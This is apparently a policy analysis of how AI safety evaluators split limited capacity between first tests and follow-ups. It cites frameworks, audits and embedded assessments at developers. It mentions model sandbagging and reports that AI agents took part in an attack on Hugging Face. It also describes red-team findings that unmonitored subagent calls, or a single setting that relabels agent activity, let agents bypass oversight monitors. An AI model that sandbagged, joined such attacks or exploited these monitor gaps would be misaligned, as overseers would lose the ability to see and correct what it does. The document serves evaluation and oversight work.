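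More access and data didn't make the lie detectors reliable in new settings. With the most access and data, the average score was 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training but only 0.67 on other kinds. More training data often slightly lowered the scores on new kinds of lie, possibly because the detectors had become too specialised. An evaluator who spends the whole budget on one detector could get excellent results on familiar kinds of lie and still miss new ones.

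These findings favour settling the terms of access before dividing the budget, but not spending all of it in the first round. For example, an evaluator could accept limited access at first on condition that it may examine the model's internal layers if the first test raises a flag. The follow-up would then use evidence that the first test lacked, so it would be less likely to share its blind spots.

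### Building hard tests early

Some tests take so long to build that an evaluator can't wait for a flag before starting. Bova and colleagues model this with a scale of danger from 0 to 10 and a threshold at 5. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level of danger that any test has revealed. If tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance of having missed the crossing when a system is d levels past the threshold is

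e^(−k × d),

where k is the sensitivity of the tests. With k = 0.5, the chance of missing the crossing all the way up to level 10 is 8%. If the evaluator has built few tests above level 6, so that k falls to 0.1 there, the chance rises to 41%.

Spending only on very hard tests has a drawback too, because the evaluator loses track of how quickly systems are approaching the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing each period's budget between harder tests and tests near the estimated frontier. They add that delay makes it more expensive to reach the same chance of detection later. These points support spending early on building tests, which may leave less for a reserve. But in a scenario where new tests reveal unexpectedly fast growth in several dangerous abilities, they call for more follow-up testing because new information has become so valuable.

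An evaluator that cuts first tests to fund a reserve should choose those cuts carefully. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulates an evaluator that wants to notice when AI systems can do tasks that take a person roughly two weeks, and that drops the hardest tasks first when money is short. If the evaluator tracks a weighted score of the tasks solved, it notices late or not at all unless it has nearly the full budget. Fitting a curve that relates success to task length, as METR does, lets it notice on time even after large cuts.

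The simulation assumes that the curve keeps the same shape for tasks the evaluator can't afford to run, which may be wrong when a new ability appears suddenly. It also assumes that a task twice as long costs twice as much. AISI found that agents' token use rises much more steeply than that, so evaluators may be even more tempted in practice to drop the hardest tasks. Cutting repeats of easy tasks is a safer way to pay for a reserve than dropping hard ones.

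### When to hold back little or nothing

An evaluator should hold nothing back if even the first follow-up would be worth less than the first tests it replaces. Let u be the value of a first test without any follow-up, v the value of resolving a flag, and c₁ and c₂ the days each takes. Let s be the chance that the evaluator can run the follow-up in time and that someone can act on the result. If the first round is almost certain to produce a flag, the evaluator should hold nothing back when

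s × v / c₂ < u / c₁.

In the example of the expiring reserve, u is 0.15 and v is 0.53, both measured in wrongly blocked systems. A first test takes three days and a follow-up takes five. The condition holds when s is below about 0.47, or 0.43 if the evaluator can run only whole tests.

The value of a first test, u, is high when its result is useful on its own, as in a comparison of average failure rates or under a rule that blocks anything the test flags. The value of a follow-up, v, is low when the decision is already settled or the follow-up would have the same errors as the first test. s is low when access is about to end or the developer can't change anything before the next decision. An evaluator ranking ten public chatbots by how often they refuse harmful requests could reasonably spend everything at once. An evaluator advising on the release of a single model that might help someone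 make a biological weapon should almost always keep a reserve, unless the developer will treat any flag as final.

If the evaluator can't estimate s, a small reserve is safer than none. In the same example, holding back ten days, enough for two follow-ups, loses at most 9% of the best plan's value, whatever s is, while holding back nothing can lose 14%.

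## How do evaluators, developers and rules divide testing today?

No developer, evaluator or regulator appears to have published what share of its testing capacity it reserves for follow-ups. Many of them test in two tiers, with cheap or scheduled tests first and deeper ones later. The arrangements differ mostly in who can decide to do more testing once the first results are in.

### Cheap tests and deep dives

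AI developers now release new versions so often that experts would struggle to examine each one fully. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on models that could cause severe harm, therefore combines a growing set of automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases with periodic "deeper dives" by experts to validate those tests. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the automated tests as cheap and the deeper dives as rigorous and less frequent.

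A deep dive can also validate an automated test by showing how often it misses a flaw, which is a different purpose from the follow-ups in the 100-day example. This is slow with ordinary models. With the error rates used so far, about one in 41 models with clean results has a flaw, so a developer that examined only models with clean results would need about 41 deep dives, on average, to find one miss. It would learn faster by running the automated test on models it already knows to be dangerous.

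Worrying results can also lead to more testing through OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders. The group can recommend approving a release, strengthening the protections or evaluating further. The company's leadership makes the final decision, so it effectively controls the reserve for follow-up tests.

The framework also has a fallback for cases where more testing may not help. If a model might be sandbagging, which means doing worse on a test than it could, OpenAI can look for a way of testing that overcomes this or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's real ability. The second option uses no testing capacity but, much like a rule that blocks every model with an unconfirmed flag, it will place unnecessary restrictions on some sound models.

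OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework its foundation in May but was rewriting it by August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes one safety review before employees can use a model outside research and another before outsiders get it. OpenAI also says it holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra. A developer willing to delay a release doesn't have to reserve calendar days for follow-up tests, because it can add them after it sees a flag, though it still needs free staff and computing. An outside evaluator with a fixed access window can't add days.

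Developers commit to much less on outside testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes three of their frameworks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI will work with third parties "when available and feasible". This wording lets the developer decide whether an outside evaluator runs a first test, and decide separately about a second.

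Any plan that uses cheap tests to trigger expensive ones needs a trigger score. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring dangerous abilities with benchmarks, expert red-teaming and other methods, and leaving a margin of safety in any threshold because risk estimates are uncertain. In a two-tier plan, that would mean calling in the experts at a benchmark score somewhat below the one that indicates danger.

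The margin uses more of the reserve because more systems need follow-up tests. Suppose a lower trigger score raises the share of flawed systems that the first test catches from 80% to 95%, but also raises the false-alarm rate from 10% to 20%. If one system in ten is flawed, the share of systems flagged rises from 17% to 27.5%. The evaluator then has about 60% more flags to follow up, and most of the extra ones are false.

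### What codes and laws require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires developers that sign it to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, and to give these evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) says the Code doesn't specify what "appropriate" means in practice.

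Evaluators get anywhere from no time to more than 20 business days with a model before its release. Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can design their own tests, fix faults in them and run them again, so much of the benefit of extra time is being able to do follow-up tests.

The same paper makes "appropriate" more concrete by proposing three levels of access. For a minor update or a low-risk model, evaluators might only send queries and read the answers. A large jump in ability could justify some access to the model's internal workings, and full access might suit cases where the release decision depends on the results. This is a sensible way to ration access, but it bases the depth of testing on what people expect beforehand. If a minor update produced a surprising flag, the evaluator would have only the shallowest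 access unless the agreement allowed more.

Some rules set a fixed schedule instead. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. This ensures regular checks, but a problem that appears a month after one audit could wait 11 months for the next unless something else prompts a review.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose scheduling checks according to how quickly the thing being checked changes. Auditors would examine a company's governance and safety culture in depth at intervals, and use automated monitoring for fast-changing things such as a model's behaviour through its programming interface. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds, and would lapse when those conditions no longer held.

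If findings lapse in this way, the evaluator can forecast some of its follow-up work. With 20 findings in force, each with a 5% chance of lapsing in a given month, it can expect an average of one retest a month. A major release might make most of the 20 lapse at once, so the busiest month could require many more retests than the average.

For now, developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses their confidential information, as Brundage and colleagues point out.

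### An investigation that tripled in length

In the summer of 2026, METR and the safety research group Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved in the attack on Hugging Face. They planned two days at OpenAI's offices and ended up spending six. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) documents the changes unusually well:

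| Visit | Purpose | Agent transcripts available | Limit on tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | Original plan | About 285 | 40 million |
| 5–6 August | Ask how OpenAI had assembled the data, and run more experiments | About 285 | 180 million |
| 15–16 August | Fill gaps in the data | About 1,300 | 400 million |

If the investigators had stopped on schedule, they would have seen less than a quarter of the transcripts they eventually reviewed. OpenAI had picked out the early transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, so they were also a poor basis for judging how common any behaviour was. METR reports that both return visits led to substantial revisions. On the second, for instance, the investigators found they had misread a recurring term in the agents' messages.

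The investigators also had 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used. Most were fragments of files, and together the entries made up a little over 70,000 distinct messages and files. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read, so the investigators had AI agents do much of the analysis. That analysis used roughly $400,000 worth of computing, ten times what the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent on all its agent runs.

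The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, which the investigators could only spot-check. The investigators found serious errors, including a draft figure that left out a large amount of data. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. METR saw no sign that the analysts had lied but wasn't confident that it would have noticed. Using a different model for the analysis, or keeping more expert hours for checking, would have made the follow-up more independent of the models under investigation.

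This case shows a weakness in the 100-day example, which treats the number of flags as uncertain but the length of each follow-up as known. Suppose each five-day follow-up has a 20% chance of taking three times as long, independently of the others. A reserve of 25 days then covers five follow-ups only if none overruns, which has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. An evaluator with little experience of a particular kind of follow-up should reserve extra days for overruns or decide beforehand when to cut an investigation short.

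However, a larger reserve at METR would not have been enough. METR supplied the staff time for the extension, but OpenAI supplied nearly everything else. It invited the investigators back twice, gave them the larger set of transcripts, raised the token limits when they asked and provided free computing. If OpenAI had ended the work after two days, METR could have spent more days on the 285 transcripts but couldn't have obtained the other thousand.

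Some follow-ups were impossible on any budget. For example, the investigators couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The Decoder reports that METR now wants investigators of such incidents to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the problem. An evaluator would have to negotiate these rights before an incident, since the developer has less reason to grant them afterwards.

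### Three weeks inside a developer

By contrast, METR's pilot at Anthropic in March 2026 had a length fixed in advance. One person spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its own agents. If all three investigators were present throughout the OpenAI visits, the two projects took similar amounts of staff time on site, 15 working days at Anthropic and 18 at OpenAI. But METR had planned only two days on site at OpenAI.

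Working inside the company made some follow-ups quick. The tester found that nobody was monitoring the calls made by subagents (helpers that an agent starts to do part of its work), and Anthropic fixed the fault in less than 24 hours. When fixes are that fast, an evaluator can test, report and retest within one visit. The tester also found that changing a single setting could relabel an agent's activity so that it bypassed the monitors. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR said that some of the vulnerabilities would have been very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

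METR's account of the pilot covers whether the monitors see and recognise harmful activity, but it doesn't mention testing whether anyone acts on the alerts. METR and Anthropic had only a tentative plan for a second visit, so no agreement would have guaranteed extra time if a problem flagged during the three weeks had taken a month to resolve.

METR still uses fixed testing periods. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system. They too found new vulnerabilities, and METR published the results in October 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single one-month assessment window. A shared window makes the companies easier to compare, but if tests of several companies raise flags in the last week, the same few staff have to do all the follow-ups.

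### Fixed, flexible and continuous assessments

The Anthropic pilot and the OpenAI investigation were both embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues compare three ways to decide how long such an assessment should last.

A fixed assessment ends on an agreed date. Both sides can plan around that date, which makes developers more willing to take part, but the assessment may end with important questions unanswered. The deadline also discourages evaluators from pursuing unexpected findings, because they might then not finish the planned tests. Evaluators must either set aside some of the agreed days for follow-up tests or rely on the developer to extend the visit, as METR did at OpenAI.

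A flexible assessment runs until the evaluators have met agreed criteria, such as completing certain tests or answering each question with a given level of confidence, so its length can grow with what they find. But neither side can predict the cost, and the work may continue after it has stopped being useful. Charnock and colleagues suggest setting a maximum length or requiring both sides to agree to any extension. These limits affect a reserve differently. Under a 30-day maximum, an evaluator that has used 20 days can count on the other ten, but if both sides must agree to an extension, the developer can refuse those ten days.

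Continuous assessments have no end date. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and bank supervisors keep staff permanently at the largest American banks. Evaluators who stay at an AI developer don't have to relearn its systems for each test, and they can check months later whether a fix still works. They can also shift time between first tests and follow-ups from day to day instead of choosing a split in advance.

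Permanent teams are expensive, though, and tie up scarce specialists. Suppose two developers each have an independent 20% chance per month of an incident that would occupy one team for the month. A single team that could go to either developer could handle every incident in 96% of months. A permanent team at each would raise that to 100% but take twice the staff. The main reasons for permanent teams are therefore the routine work they do between incidents and the access they already have when one happens. Permanent teams may also grow too close to the people they assess, so Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues based elsewhere review their findings.

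The same paper considers what should trigger a follow-up when evaluators are not always present. Possible triggers include a large increase in a model's abilities, new tools or permissions for agents, changes to monitoring, and serious incidents. Only the developer can see many of these, so evaluators must rely on it to report them. Unannounced visits would reduce that dependence, but they are hard to arrange when evaluators need security vetting and access to sensitive systems.

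Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes. Where that isn't yet possible, they would accept regular visits of flexible length, plus follow-ups when a trigger occurs. Their argument for continuous assessment depends on how fast developers change their systems, and they accept that periodic visits could be enough where systems change slowly.

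By September 2026 the heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI had committed their companies to embedded assessments. Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of internal risk staff. Under his proposal, Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the team's reports but couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised employee-like access. In November, Apollo Research agreed to place a team of six at OpenAI for four months, which is far longer than METR's visits but still a fixed term.

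### Seventeen random audits every three months

One proposal for embedded auditors does give a number for the first round. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) worry that AI now writes so much of the leading developers' code that staff may no longer understand it. They propose that auditors pick pieces of research or engineering work and question the people responsible, much as in an oral exam. If those people couldn't explain the work without AI help, the company would have to pause any release that depends on it until they could.

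The arithmetic is the same as for repeated trials of a model. If 25% of all such work would fail an audit, the chance that 17 random audits find no failure is 0.75¹⁷, or about 0.8%, so they have a 99% chance of finding at least one. Bodkin and colleagues call this a modest budget for three months. Lower failure rates need many more audits:

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
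|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits would have an 83% chance of finding at least one failure if 10% of the work would fail, but only a 58% chance if 5% would. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose some audits based on warning signs, such as a lack of human review, and others at random.

The calculation assumes random selection and independent failures. Drawing at random from all the work largely satisfies these assumptions, even if the failures are concentrated in a few teams. Auditors could save a lot of preparation by choosing four teams and auditing several pieces of work from each, but they would be more likely to miss failures. If a quarter of all teams would fail every audit and the rest would pass every one, the 17 audits would be equivalent to only four independent ones, with a 68% chance of finding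 a failure.

The calculation also assumes that auditors never pass work that should fail. If they wrongly passed a fifth of such work, they would need 21 audits instead of 17 to keep the 99% chance.

Finding one failure in 17 audits is quite likely even if only 5% of the work would fail, so it doesn't show that the rate is 25%. A failure is meant to trigger closer scrutiny, which takes capacity beyond the 17 audits. The people responsible have to fill the gaps in their understanding, and the auditors have to check that they have. At a failure rate of 25%, the 17 audits would produce an average of 4.25 failures. If failures are independent, capacity for seven checks would cover all of them about 96% of the time. Appeals could add to the demand, because a review board may order a new audit by a different team.

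The proposal also includes some low-effort screening. Auditors first read the code, records and results, and can skip the meeting if the evidence of understanding is good or the risk is low. They can't skip it for work they drew at random, because that would undermine the statistical guarantee. The auditors therefore have discretion only over the part of their budget that isn't committed to random audits.

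### Who controls the reserve

| Arrangement | First tests | Follow-ups | Who can decide on more testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal testing | Automated evaluations | Deep dives and further evaluations | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from its safety group |
| Short access before a release | Tests within the window | Whatever fits into the remaining days | The evaluator until the window closes, then the developer |
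| METR's pilot at Anthropic | Three weeks by one person | A second visit, tentatively planned | The evaluator during the visit, then both sides |
| Investigation at OpenAI | Two days | Four more days | OpenAI, by invitation |
| Continuous assessment | Ongoing | Targeted investigations | Mainly the evaluator, within its access rights |
| Comprehension audits | Random and targeted audits | Checks on failed work | The auditors, within a limit on the number of audits |

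In most of these arrangements, the evaluator controls its own staff time and the developer controls access. An evaluator that reserves staff without securing access may be unable to use them. A developer may also offer more days of access at short notice, when the evaluator's specialists are busy elsewhere. A contract could address both problems by specifying how many extra days the evaluator can claim after a flag and what access it will have on those days.

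Outsiders can rarely tell whether an evaluator chose a good split, because reports usually describe what the evaluator found, not how it planned to use its capacity. METR's account of the OpenAI investigation comes closest to providing this information. It gives the planned and actual days, the data available at each visit and the cost of computing. SecureBio also helps by publishing its access windows. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months, covering the scope, findings, evidence, limitations and any recommendations the developer has not yet addressed.

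To judge the split, readers would also need to know how much capacity the evaluator planned for each round, recorded before testing began and measured in whichever units could run out. They would need the number of flags, how many the evaluator followed up, how many of those it confirmed and how long each follow-up took. If the evaluator left some flags unresolved, the report should explain why. Otherwise, readers might conclude from unused days that the reserve was too large when in fact the developer had refused access.

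Readers could use these figures to tell apart failures that need different remedies. Suppose two evaluators each planned 75 days of first tests and 25 days of follow-ups. One raised four flags but resolved only three, because each follow-up took eight days instead of five. The other raised nine flags and resolved five, each in the expected five days. The first evaluator needs better estimates of how long follow-ups take, and the second may have underestimated its flag rate. Evaluators would have to publish the same figures for several rounds, including those in which nothing went wrong, because even a well-chosen reserve in the 100-day example runs short about a quarter of the time.
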